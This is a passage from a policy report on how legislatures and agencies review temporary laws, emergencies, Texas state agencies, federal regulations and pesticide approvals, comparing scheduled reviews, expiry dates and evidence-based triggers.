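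| Texas agencies | Staff of a legislative commission | The legislature, by passing a bill | The agency closes within a year |

### Temporary laws in Israel

Supporters of temporary laws often describe them as experiments in which legislators try a policy, measure the results and then decide whether to keep it. The legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov studied temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), and his results cast doubt on their supposed link with experiment and better regulation. According to his summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, temporary laws rose from 3.49 per cent of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the 19th, which sat from 2013 to 2015. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary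 to the common belief that they rarely do.

Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in the companion study *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה*, examined every law in the Knesset's database from February 1949 to June 2018. They classed a law as temporary if its title carried the official label for temporary laws. The Knesset passed 172 such laws in the last, incomplete decade of that period, compared with 170 in its first forty years. The method misses laws that expire without carrying the label, so the true number is probably higher. Some of the rise could also come from drafters using the label more consistently.

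The government proposed most of these laws, and its share in each Knesset from 2003 was between 78.5 and 92.3 per cent. It had good reason to favour them, because since 1988 an average of 86.9 per cent of its temporary bills had passed, compared with 67.3 per cent of all its bills.

The researchers examined 68 temporary laws in detail, which they do not present as a representative sample. Only 12 of the laws were meant to test a policy, while 27 responded to a crisis or to some other problem that legislators expected to be temporary. Fifty-nine of the 68, including six of the 12 experiments, had no clause requiring an evaluation.

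By March 2016, 53 of the 68 laws had ended, but they had often lasted longer than planned. The average life was five years, whereas the laws with a clearly stated term were initially set to last about 20 months on average. Thirty were extended at least once, and about 20 of those were extended again. It was also hard to establish which laws had expired. The Knesset's database listed 23 as still in force and a commercial database listed 18, but the researchers found 15 when they checked for themselves.

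A policy may also outlast the temporary law that created it. In 2001 the Knesset approved a trial of voluntary national service for young men. Three years later the government reported that the trial had succeeded but asked to keep the law temporary. The finance ministry argued that too many volunteers were dropping out, a criterion that was not in the law. The committee chairman called the request an insult to the Knesset, but his committee agreed to an extension, and the scheme became permanent in 2006.

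### Reviews that reached the Knesset too late

The best-known Israeli case is a 2003 law that bars most Palestinians in the occupied territories from joining a spouse in Israel. The Knesset passed it for one year during a wave of violence, and several members said they would have opposed a permanent version. By June 2018 the authorities had extended or amended it 19 times. The government could extend the law by order if the Knesset approved in a single vote, without a committee first examining the evidence. In a 2009 debate, the interior minister could not remember how many humanitarian exceptions he had granted in the past year when a member asked him, and the Knesset approved the extension.

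A better-designed law can fail in the same way. In 1999 the Knesset banned human cloning for five years and told an expert committee to report to the health minister every year on scientific developments. When the ban was about to expire, the chair of the Knesset's science committee complained that the experts had found gaps in the law but had not told the Knesset, although everyone knew the deadline. They had discussed the subject only among themselves. Later reviews went better. In 2016 a leading stem cell researcher explained the new techniques to the science committee, and legislators widened the legal definition of cloning to cover them.

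The most carefully designed law in the sample was a three-year law on the book trade, passed in 2013. It set up an advisory committee to report annually on prices, competition and the range of books, and it let the minister extend the law only after looking at the data. A new culture minister opposed the law and appointed a second committee, which advised her to let the experiment run its course with some changes. She had the law repealed early instead. The Knesset committee handling the repeal received the report shortly before the meeting, and only after an opposition member pressed for it. The law may have been a bad one, but repealing it early lost most of what the experiment could have shown.

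The pandemic made temporary laws normal for a time. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, found that 50 of the 74 laws the Knesset passed in about eight months of 2020 were temporary, compared with 100 of 625 between 2015 and 2019. One of the temporary laws from 2020 let the security service track the phones of people exposed to the virus. Its initial term was 21 days, and it was extended into January 2021. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that most of the pandemic laws had no procedure for extending them, and that the few that did left the decision largely to the government.

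In his later work, he still prefers such laws to the main alternative in a crisis, emergency regulations, which ministers can make without a vote in the Knesset. *Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) calls temporary laws "the lesser evil" of the two. He wants every temporary law to include a duty to evaluate it, and he wants the Knesset to keep the power to extend it.

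### Emergencies that presidents renew

Israel has also been in a formal state of emergency since 1948, which the Knesset has extended every year. The US Congress tried to prevent such long emergencies with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. When a president declares a national emergency, more than 130 special powers become available. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a group that monitors the US government, lists the act's three original safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end it at any time without the president's signature, and Congress would consider every six months whether to end it.

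The third safeguard is a review clause. As printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, it requires that every six months each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency. Congress has treated this as optional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both houses appear to read the clause as allowing a fast-track vote every six months if a member introduces a resolution, and they hold no vote if nobody does. In testimony for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Soren Dayton dated the start of real congressional review to 2019, more than forty years after the act passed.

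Dayton blamed a 1983 Supreme Court decision for breaking the system. The court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress then had to use a joint resolution, which usually means finding enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Congress did end the Covid emergency in April 2023, but President Biden had already planned to let it end in May.

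PolicyRisk, citing the Brennan Center, reports that 43 national emergencies were in force in early 2026. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. If Congress voted on each one every six months, each house would hold 86 votes a year, which may partly explain why members never made a habit of it. Most of these emergencies support foreign sanctions that many legislators want to keep, so repeated renewal does not prove that the renewals were mistaken. But the president can prevent an emergency from expiring each year just by issuing a notice, while opponents need a majority large enough to override a veto.

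This matters more when presidents use emergency powers more often. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Trump has used these powers more than his predecessors did, and calls on Congress and the courts to restrain him. The *Article One Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill from June 2026, would set dates on which emergencies end. Earlier versions would have ended a new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. That would reverse the present arrangement, because an emergency would end if Congress did nothing.

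### Short debates in Britain

In Britain, Parliament votes on renewals, but often with little time and few options. After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. It kept the law in force by renewing it regularly and passing several new versions, until permanent legislation passed in 2000 replaced it. Commons rules normally limit debate on a renewal order to 90 minutes, and members can accept or reject the order but not amend it.

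In 2003, four members of the House of Lords debated the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. The country's highest court ruled in December 2004 that this power was incompatible with human rights, and Parliament replaced it the following March with control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. Parliament renewed those every year until a new government replaced them in 2011. The annual votes gave critics a regular chance to object, but the main changes followed a court judgment and a change of government rather than a failed renewal.

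The six-monthly votes under the Coronavirus Act were similarly one-sided. The Commons kept the temporary provisions in force by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 it kept them in force without a formal vote. MPs had to accept or reject the temporary provisions as a whole, including help for the health service that hardly anyone wanted to lose. Rejecting them would not have ended the lockdowns, because ministers had imposed most lockdown restrictions under a 1984 public health act that had no expiry date.

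The first of these votes still gave critics some bargaining power. Dozens of Conservative MPs supported an amendment that would have required Parliament's approval before new national restrictions took effect, a subject the motion itself did not cover. The Speaker did not allow a vote on the amendment, but the health secretary promised to consult Parliament in advance wherever possible.

### How Texas reviews an agency

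Texas has people from outside an agency prepare its review. Under the state's 1977 sunset law, most agencies on the schedule close on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which describes the process in *Sunset in Texas* (2025), has ten legislators and two members of the public, and employs its own staff.

The current cycle began in September 2025, when the agencies under review published self-evaluations. Over the next 16 months, the staff study each agency, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report. The commission holds a hearing, where the agency can reply, and meets again to vote on recommendations. These go into a bill that the legislature considers between January and June 2027. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

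The staff first ask whether the state still needs the agency. They also work through a list of questions in the law, such as whether the agency duplicates another one, handles complaints promptly or could do its job with less burdensome rules. The list also covers whether the agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them and how they affect its work.

The Sunset Advisory Commission later checks whether agencies have carried out its recommendations that became law. In 2023 the legislature passed all 15 bills containing the commission's recommendations for 21 agencies and other bodies. The commission's *Compliance Report* (2025) assesses whether those bodies had carried out 159 changes in the law. After the 2018 surveillance renewal, the FBI ignored the requirement to get a court order for years, and a similar routine check would probably have alerted Congress sooner.

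### What the Texas totals count

According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. It has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7 per cent of the number of reviews) and another 54 (about 9 per cent) while moving or merging their work. Since 2001, 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law.

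The commission counts these results itself and has an interest in good ones. Its 80 per cent success rate is also less impressive because ten of its 12 members are legislators, who can tailor recommendations to what they expect their colleagues to accept. The rate shows that the legislature does not ignore the reviews, but it is weak evidence of how ambitious they are.

The savings estimates also call for caution. The Sunset Advisory Commission estimates that the 2024–25 reviews will save a net $135 million over five years. It attributes more than $147 million to one change, a requirement that the prison system place inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster, so the other changes together must cost more than they save. The Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) shows the prison bill improving the budget by only about $1.5 million in the first two years, out of $151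 million over five, so almost all of the benefit is still a forecast.

An abolished agency's work may also continue under another body. Reviewers had criticised the Texas Lottery Commission for being too passive, and in 2025 the legislature ended it by declining to pass a bill to continue it. A separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and ordered another, narrower review of the lottery in 2028–29.

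Critics on the right think the process now does the opposite of what was intended. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that a bill to continue an agency "must pass", so interest groups use it to add powers and programmes. Supporters of a surveillance power can use the same kind of bargaining to widen it. The foundation wants the commission to concentrate on abolishing agencies. That would remove some opportunities for lobbying, but it would also give up the changes to surviving agencies, which are most of what the reviews produce.

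Legislators can also change the expiry dates. A bill that the Texas Legislature considered in 2025 would have postponed the veterinary board's expiry from 2027 to 2033. Postponement can be sensible if a review would come too soon after a reform, but it lets an agency with influential supporters avoid scrutiny.

### Why other states gave up

The Texas process suggests why cost was a common complaint in the states that stopped using their sunset laws. A review takes professional staff many months, followed by hearings and a bill, and the usual conclusion is that the agency should continue. Texas makes this manageable by spreading its reviews of 134 agencies and other bodies over 12 years, or about 22 in each two-year cycle. A part-time legislature that reviewed every board every four years would have to either do three times as much work for the same number of bodies or review them badly.

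States can reduce the burden of review by reviewing fewer agencies. According to Baugus and Bose, some states review all agencies created by statute, some review only licensing and regulatory bodies, some review a selected list, and some let the legislature choose each time. Letting the legislature choose takes the least work but gives up much of the advantage of a fixed review date, because the legislature can leave out an agency that nobody wants to disturb. Reviews covering many agencies have nevertheless become more popular over the last two decades, according to the Knee Center.

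### Occupational licences

Licensing rules suit scheduled review well because their harm is spread across many people. Requiring a licence to work in a trade can keep newcomers out and raise prices a little for every customer. The people kept out may never complain, while existing licence holders have a reason to defend the requirement.

Texas law therefore makes reviewers ask whether a licence is the least restrictive way to protect the public, and whether private certification or ordinary law could do so instead. They must also consider whether training requirements keep out people on low incomes. In two successive legislative sessions before 2025, sunset reviews led to the removal of 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses. These permissions covered low-risk work such as training guard dogs and teaching estate agents. The reviews also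 ended eight low-risk health regulation programmes.

Texas's alcohol laws are an even clearer example of rules that had outlived their circumstances. When the commission reviewed the state's alcohol regulator in 2018–19, the laws had hardly changed since 1935, soon after Prohibition ended. Texas had 75 kinds of alcohol licence and permit, and it regulated beer and ale separately based only on their alcohol content. The legislature cut the number to 36 and merged the two systems. A harm threshold probably wouldn't have triggered that review, because nothing had suddenly gone wrong.

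In another case, four boards that licensed psychologists, social workers and other therapists had built up serious backlogs of applications and complaints. The sunset review led the state to combine the boards under one council, but a limit on waiting times could also have triggered a review whenever the backlog grew too long.

The number of licences removed does not measure how much the public gained. Abolishing a permit that costs little and takes an afternoon to obtain matters less than shortening a year of compulsory training. To measure the gain, researchers would need to track prices, complaints and new entrants in each trade after the change, and compare them with those in similar trades that still require licences.

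### Why some reviews changed more than others

The reviews that led to changes differ most clearly from the others in that independent evidence reached the decision-makers in time. Texas legislators receive a published report and have months to consider it, while presidents renew emergencies without having to persuade anyone. Members of the Knesset changed the cloning law in 2016 after hearing from a scientist, but in 2009 they extended the family law based on statements by a minister who did not have the figures.

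But good evidence was not enough for the book law, because the minister who received it had already made up her mind. The usefulness of evidence also depends on what decision-makers can do with it. The Texas legislature can keep an agency and change dozens of rules at once, whereas MPs voting on the Coronavirus Act could only keep all of its temporary provisions or reject them all. If legislators can change part of a measure when they renew it, those who dislike some of it have a reason to study it, even if they would never let it lapse.

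These comparisons have serious limits, because nobody assigned the methods at random. A licence for guard dog trainers is much easier to abolish than a power that a president describes as essential to national security. A Texas-style commission might achieve far less if it had to review sanctions or terrorism laws, where much of the evidence is secret. Texas is also one of the states that kept its system, and states whose reviews achieved little were more likely to drop them. The Israeli researchers chose their 68 laws for close study, not to estimate how often such laws fail.

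Texas offers a partial test of how much the threat of expiry adds, because some bodies go through sunset review even though the legislature cannot use it to abolish them. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission, this was true of nine of the 12 bodies in the 2024–25 cycle, including four river authorities. The commission still directed all four to improve their planning and their handling of contracts. A well-staffed review can therefore produce instructions without the threat of expiry. Comparing how fully these bodies and those that can be abolished carry out their instructions would help to separate the effect of the review from the effect of the threat.

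## Regulatory lookback: review duties with and without expiry

The Texas reviews of bodies that the legislature cannot abolish suggest that a good review can achieve something without the threat of expiry. US federal regulation is a much larger test. Since 1981, federal agencies have been legally required to review many of their regulations within ten years, but a regulation stays in force even if nobody reviews it. Agencies have largely neglected these reviews. Both Trump administrations tried to fix this by making regulations expire, which creates different problems.

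### Section 610

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review rules with a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", such as small businesses and local governments. Agencies had ten years to review the rules already in force, and they must review each new one within ten years of publishing it. They must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has attracted, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how much technology or the economy has changed. Every year they must list the rules they are about to review and invite comments, but they need not publish their conclusions.

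Congress did not define "significant" or "substantial", and it set no penalty for missing the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) describes how agencies used this freedom to avoid reviews. The easiest way was to decide at the outset that a rule had no significant impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said this of a rule that would cost more than 5,000 small businesses over $5,000 each. Other agencies argued that the impact came from the statute behind a rule, or from the states that carried it out, rather than from the rule itself.

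Congress tried to strengthen the act in 1996, partly by letting courts review whether agencies complied. Over the next two and a half years, the EPA certified 96 per cent of its proposed rules as having no significant impact on small entities, nearly 20 percentage points more than before. The change may therefore have reduced the number of rules that agencies had to review.

Agencies could also avoid a review by amending the rule. In *Willful Blindness*, the lawyer Michael See (2006) found that many agencies treated any amendment as restarting the ten-year clock. This is reasonable if the agency reconsiders the whole rule, but often it considers only the amendment. See's main example is the EPA's limits on emissions from diesel engines in construction machinery. The agency issued the first limits in 1994 and a fourth round in 2004, when it assessed the extra cost of the new round but not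 the total cost of all four. It had never announced a review of the 1994 rule. The limits may well have been worth their full cost, but the agency could not find out without a fixed baseline.

### Counting the missing reviews

Nobody knows exactly how many reviews agencies have skipped, because there is no complete list of rules due for review. In 1992 an official at the Small Business Administration, which represents small firms within the government, asked at least 83 departments and agencies what they had done. Of the 55 that replied, 13 had published the review plan that the law required. The official had no power to make the others comply and did not pursue the matter.

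The Congressional Research Service later compared the number of planned actions with the number of Section 610 reviews in the government's twice-yearly agenda of planned regulations. In June 2004 agencies listed 416 actions that could significantly affect small entities, but only 35 reviews. In December they listed 408 actions and 31 reviews, 27 of which had already appeared in June. The Department of Commerce listed 97 such actions in June and 61 in December, but no reviews in either edition. The research service concluded that agencies were probably reviewing less than 10 per cent of the rules that affected small entities.

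The comparison is crude because the agenda lists planned rules, while Section 610 applies to rules published years earlier. For this reason, See tracked individual rules. He read all 309 final rules that four agencies published in 1993 and found 37 that the agencies had described as having a significant impact on small entities. About twelve years later, the agencies had not announced a Section 610 review of any of the 37.

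Those 37 rules represent fewer than 37 separate decisions. Fourteen were fishing regulations, which the Department of Commerce often replaces within a few years. Another 21 seem to have been parts of one package on food labelling, which the health department published on a single day with a single analysis of its effects. But the missing reviews still matter, because the food labelling rules affected a large industry and were meant to last.

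In his study, See also examined what happened after agencies announced 154 reviews between 1997 and 2005. In 97 cases no final rule followed. Fifteen reviews led to rules that reduced the burden on small entities, and 26 led to rules that increased it. See considers this a failure because Congress wanted to reduce burdens. He had worked for the Small Business Administration and was a lawyer for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, when he published the study. A review that finds a rule too weak can be just as serious as one that finds it too strict. If both kinds count, at least 41 of the 154 reviews, or more than a quarter, were followed by a meaningful change, although See's method cannot show that the reviews caused the changes.

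Later figures suggest that little has improved. *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, counted 388 completed EPA actions affecting small entities since 1998. The EPA had finished or begun reviews of 46 rules since 1997. The institute found no lawsuit challenging an agency for neglecting Section 610, though courts have been able to hear such cases since 1996.

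### Reviews that agencies chose to do

Agencies review their rules mostly on their own initiative. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) studied nine departments and agencies that had issued almost 60 per cent of all final federal rules from 2001 to 2006. These agencies reported more than 1,300 reviews in those six years. Section 610 or other laws required some of the reviews, but agencies had started most of the others themselves, often because a company had petitioned for a change, technology had advanced or their own staff had noticed a problem.

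The mandatory reviews most often led to no change, while officials said that discretionary reviews led to action more often. In the December 2006 agenda, the EPA attributed 63 of 64 changes to existing rules to its own discretion and one to a mandatory review. The Agricultural Marketing Service completed 11 Section 610 reviews and changed nothing. For nine of them, it explained that it had already amended the rules "numerous times" before the ten years were up.

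This may be weaker evidence against scheduled review than it seems, because agencies naturally chose to review rules they already suspected were faulty. Suppose an agency has 100 rules, 20 of which need changing. Complaints lead it to 16 of the faulty rules, and it fixes them all. A scheduled review of the other 84 then finds the last four. The reviews that followed complaints have a success rate of 100 per cent and the scheduled ones just under 5 per cent, even though the scheduled reviews found every fault that the complaints had missed.

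The scheduled reviews were also expensive. The agency carried out 21 of them for each fault it found. At £40,000 a review, the figure used for the benefits office, each fault cost £840,000 to find. That may be worth paying for a serious fault but not for an outdated form. The agency could reduce the cost by checking all 84 rules briefly and studying only the doubtful ones in depth.

The records also overstate how often the reviews that agencies chose to do led to change. Officials told GAO that they often did not report such a review when it changed nothing. The EPA's figure of 63 out of 64 is a share of the changes, not a success rate, and it does not show how many of the agency's reviews led to no change.

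GAO's study also doesn't strictly compare scheduled reviews with triggered ones, because some of the reviews that agencies chose to do followed a calendar. The Department of Agriculture generally reviewed its major rules every five years as a matter of policy, and the Federal Aviation Administration worked on a three-year cycle. The study is therefore better evidence that agencies get more from reviews they want to do than it is evidence that fixed dates are useless.

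Two cases support scheduled review more directly. A separate law requires banking regulators to look for outdated or unduly burdensome rules every ten years. One of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, attributed at least four changes in its own rules to that duty, and the regulators together sent Congress more than 180 proposals, some of which became law. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, found in a review that companies had never been able to use a 1988 standard for mechanical presses, because it required a form of validation that was not available to them. A trigger based on accidents would probably have missed this problem, because an unused standard doesn't cause accidents. OSHA chose its reviews partly by its own criteria and partly by those of Section 610.

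Many of the mandatory reviews were too weak to find such faults. One agency relied entirely on public comments and concluded that its rule needed no changes because it had received none. Outside groups told GAO they rarely knew reviews were taking place, so the lack of comments was poor evidence that they were satisfied. Officials often lacked baseline data for old rules, so they could not measure what the rules had achieved. They said the biggest obstacle was a lack of time and staff, and some said reviews were the first work they cut when money was short. Some outside groups suggested that an agency should study two to five important rules thoroughly each year instead of giving many a cursory look.

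### Presidential orders to look back

GAO notes that every president from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush also pressed agencies to reconsider existing rules. Barack Obama's version, Executive Order 13563 of January 2011, required executive agencies to write plans for periodically reviewing their significant regulations. Agencies then had to report their progress to the White House budget office. As with Section 610, a rule stayed in force if nobody reviewed it.

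The early results look much better than those of Section 610. According to GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), 22 agencies had planned 665 reviews and completed 246 by the end of August 2013. They amended their regulations after 225 of these, or 91 per cent, and decided after only three that no action was necessary. The rate is probably high because of how agencies chose their projects. They could list changes they already intended to make, and 44 of the 246 reviews led to amendments that responded to new statutes.

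Some of the changes were valuable, by the agencies' own estimates. The health department expected to save hospitals and other providers more than $5 billion over five years by removing requirements such as special training for some staff who gave blood transfusions. But agencies quantified the savings for only 38 of the 246 reviews, and GAO did not check whether the expected results had occurred.

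Brookings' *Assessing regulatory retrospective review under the Obama administration* covers the programme to its end. By July 2016 the same 22 agencies had a largely new list of 459 projects, and 238 of these had produced final rules by the following April. About 14 per cent of those rules were "major", compared with 2 per cent of all federal rules. Rules usually counted as major because they had an economic effect of more than $100 million a year. The budget office reported about 800 completed reviews in total. Even if every review had produced a rule, those rules would have made up only 3.6 per cent of the rules agencies issued in those years.

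One success was the repeal of an EPA requirement for petrol pumps to capture fuel vapour. Newer cars captured the vapour themselves, so the pump equipment had gradually become unnecessary. The EPA estimated that the repeal would save $87 million a year, yet the proposal attracted only 30 comments. A rule that slowly becomes obsolete may annoy people too little to prompt a campaign against it, even when its total cost is large.

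Brookings calls the programme credible but small. It could not establish how many of the changes agencies would have made anyway, or whether the new rules reduced costs overall. Critics complained that agencies recycled old proposals and counted new requirements as lookbacks. *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, studied four agencies and found mostly "business as usual". It blamed this partly on agencies' lack of impartiality when they judge their own rules. It also found that the road safety regulator had completed 92 evaluations of its programmes' costs or effectiveness since 1973, so some agencies can regularly measure results without an expiry date.

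### Making unreviewed rules expire

Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most national regulations lapse about ten years after registration unless the government remakes them. The attorney-general can postpone some expiry dates or align several so that a department can review related regulations together. GAO's interviewees recommended the same kind of grouping in the United States. Either house of the Australian Parliament can usually reject a remade regulation, so the department that wants to keep it does not fully control its renewal.

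The US health department tried to enforce the review duty in Section 610 by putting expiry dates on its regulations. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, it adopted the SUNSET rule. Most of its regulations would have expired unless the department assessed them on time, generally within ten years, and fully reviewed those that significantly affected small entities. The Biden administration postponed the rule before it could take effect and withdrew it in 2022.

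The department's earlier record suggests why someone might want such a rule and why it would be risky. In each of its two 2004 agendas, the department listed more than 60 planned actions affecting small entities and one Section 610 review. When See looked, it had also announced no Section 610 review of its 1993 food labelling rules. If those rules had carried a ten-year expiry date and the department had behaved the same way, they would have lapsed in 2003. Supporters of expiry would reply that the threat of losing the rules would have forced the department to review them, but the SUNSET rule never ran long enough to test this.

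### Executive Order 14270

President Trump revived the idea in April 2025 with Executive Order 14270, which directed several agencies to put expiry dates on regulations they had issued under listed energy laws. Existing regulations would expire after one year and new ones after no more than five, unless the agency extended them. It could do so any number of times, for up to five years each time. The order exempted permitting systems that Congress had authorised, and it applied only as far as other laws allowed.

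The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, read those exceptions broadly. It left out regulations it needed to carry out its legal duties and concentrated on those it considered outdated, redundant or seldom used. In its October 2025 rule, FERC (2025) put expiry dates on 53 regulations and gave a reason for each. Seventeen dealt with parts of a natural gas law that Congress had repealed. Another ten contained obsolete filing requirements, such as paper copies of maps. One had mattered only between 2003 and 2005.

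For most of these regulations, the expiry date worked as a delayed repeal. FERC had already reviewed them and decided they were no longer useful, and the year's delay gave others time to object. After an objection to one of them, FERC removed its expiry date in December 2025. The other 52 were due to expire on 5 December 2026 unless FERC extended them. This process was a sensible way to clear out old rules, but it provides little evidence about whether expiry dates produce serious reviews of rules that still matter.

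In May 2026, eight months after the order's deadline, the Department of Energy (2026) went further and issued a rule that would put expiry dates on 28 parts of its regulations. Twenty-one parts would expire after one year, and the other seven, which cover matters such as classified information, worker safety and security staff at nuclear sites, would expire after five. The department left out some nuclear safety rules because they support an accident compensation system that its contractors rely on. It feared that even the possibility of expiry would make contractors less willing to work for it.

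The department used a fast procedure, meant for uncontroversial changes, in which a rule takes effect unless it attracts significant objections. Marshall (2026), in *DOE moves to sunset ‘outdated’ regulations*, reported that critics thought the plan bypassed public comment and would hinder safety. A group of state attorneys general, including those of New York and Washington, submitted *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled “Zero-Based Regulating”* (2026) on 29 June, the comment deadline. The law firm note *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the rule on 9 July because of adverse comments, four days before it would have taken effect.

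Despite the withdrawal, the Department of Energy can still adopt the plan through the ordinary procedure, in which it must answer the objections first. It published a proposal with identical terms, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), alongside the withdrawn rule.

### Who benefits from neglect

The Department of Energy argued that a promise alone gives an agency too little incentive to review its rules, and the history of Section 610 supports that argument. The department's plan would have closed one of the old loopholes, because amending a regulation would not have postponed its expiry date.

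But an expiry date gives an agency a reason to review a rule only if the agency might want to keep it. Officials who dislike a rule can let it expire by neglecting the review, just as officials who like a rule can keep it under Section 610 by doing the same. The department had stated its general view that a regulation should go unless a statute requires it or it is critical to the public interest. Its staff would have had little reason to look for evidence in favour of most of the rules, and those who wanted to keep one would have had to argue against the department's stated preference.

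The plan also required more explanation for keeping a rule than for dropping it. The department would have had to publish a written decision to extend a regulation, but it promised only to ask the public about the costs and benefits of an extension before letting a regulation expire. An agency repealing a regulation usually has to propose the repeal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can examine. Expiry could let it remove a regulation, even a safeguard, with less scrutiny.

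Supporters of expiry can point to large numbers of deleted rules. The department cited Idaho, which reviewed its whole regulatory code in 2019 and rescinded more than 19,000 restrictions. Such totals are hard to interpret because they can combine rules that had been obsolete for decades with rules that still protected people. FERC's list shows how quickly obsolete provisions can add up.

### How many rules an agency can review

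Both methods fail if agencies have too few people to do the reviews, and with an expiry date, useful rules may lapse by accident. The Congressional Research Service estimated that agencies issue about 300 significant final rules a year, and about 70 major ones. If every significant rule needed a review after ten years, agencies would eventually need to complete about 300 reviews a year. Under the Obama order, 22 agencies completed 246 in about 31 months, or roughly 95 a year. Reviewing every significant rule would therefore require more than three times that pace, while reviewing only the major ones would require a slower one. Repeat reviews would add to the total, and a five-year cycle would need twice as many reviews as a ten-year one.

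These figures are only a rough guide, because one review may cover a single sentence about airbags and another may cover 131 banking regulations. They still suggest that giving every rule an expiry date would require more reviews than the agencies could complete. Limiting expiry dates to major rules would help, but some major rules are routine, such as the annual rules that open the hunting season for migratory birds. The research service suggested that someone outside the agency could exempt such rules from review.

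It also suggested penalizing the agency while leaving the rule in force. Congress could withhold part of the budget of an agency that had missed its reviews, or let courts do more than order the agency to complete them. Agencies could also publish a list of which rules were due for review and which reviews they had completed. This would make missed reviews visible, but Congress would still have to be willing to act on them.

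A few agencies have kept to a schedule without such penalties. The Department of Transportation set out to review all its regulations over ten years and reported 406 reviews under that plan between 2001 and 2006. The Federal Trade Commission publishes a timetable for reviewing each of its rules about once every ten years, and reviews a rule earlier when the market changes. GAO's 2014 study found that all six of the commission's completed reviews led to changes. Six reviews are a small sample, and the commission chose this system itself, so the same timetable might achieve much less at an agency that did not want it.

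## Pesticide approvals: both methods in one system

Pesticide law applies both methods to the same products. In the United States and the European Union, regulators re-examine each pesticide on a schedule, and they can also reopen a decision early if new evidence suggests a danger. The two systems differ most when a scheduled review runs late. An American product stays on sale, while a European approval ends unless the authorities renew or extend it.

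### Special Review

No company may sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA has registered it. The registration stays valid until the agency changes or cancels it. Since the 1970s the EPA has been able to reopen registrations through a procedure called Special Review. *Criteria for initiation of Special Review* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2007) requires "a validated test or other significant evidence" that a use may cause serious acute injury or a longer-term harm such as cancer, birth defects or delayed poisoning. For the longer-term harms, the EPA considers the danger to each person and the number of people at risk.

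This trigger is more flexible than the leak limit at Davis-Besse, because officials judge the evidence instead of waiting for a measurement to exceed a fixed limit. They can act on a slow harm before anyone falls ill, but only if someone has run a suitable test.

According to EPA's *Key Steps in the Special Review Process*, the agency first warns the manufacturer privately and gives it a short time to dispute the concern. If the concern remains, the EPA opens a public review and issues a preliminary decision and then a final one. J. J. Keller's *Expedited procedures* (2022), a reprint of the federal rules, shows that in an urgent case the agency may start cancelling or suspending a pesticide without Special Review. EPA's *Special Review Process* reports that more than 100 pesticides have gone through Special Review since the 1970s, or roughly two a year.

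### Review every 15 years

Scheduled review grew out of a one-time effort to catch up on older pesticides. In 1988 Congress told the EPA to re-examine every pesticide first registered before November 1984. The agency demanded missing safety studies from manufacturers, restricted or ended some uses, and, by its own account, finished in 2008. By then Congress had made review permanent. A 2007 amendment required the EPA to review each pesticide every 15 years and set a first deadline of 1 October 2022 for 726 cases, each covering one or more related ingredients.

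EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) reports that, a few days before that date, the agency had issued 582 decisions, of which 140 (24 per cent) cancelled some or all uses of a pesticide. Nearly 70 per cent of the completed decisions on conventional pesticides, a group that includes most farm chemicals, required new measures to reduce risk.

These reviews led to real changes, though many were modest. Where the EPA acted to protect human health from conventional pesticides, 98 per cent of cases involved protective equipment or engineering controls, which work only if people use them. Sixty per cent involved lower application rates, and 20 per cent involved cancelled uses. Cancelling a use may cost a manufacturer little if few farmers still relied on it. The totals also depend on what the agency counts. In an earlier EPA tally, 51 per cent of decisions on antimicrobial products,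 such as disinfectants, had imposed new measures, while in the 2022 update the share with finalised measures was nearly 30 per cent.

The EPA could have acted on any urgent risk without waiting for the schedule, yet it still found uses to cancel in 140 cases during scheduled review. This suggests that the trigger had missed many risks, or that the risks were real but not urgent. The schedule itself may also have weakened the trigger. Officials who know that a full review is coming have a reason to leave a suspected problem until then, much as critics of Section 215 had a reason to wait for its expiry date. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could check how long before each cancellation the decisive evidence had been available.

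### A deadline that moved, then passed

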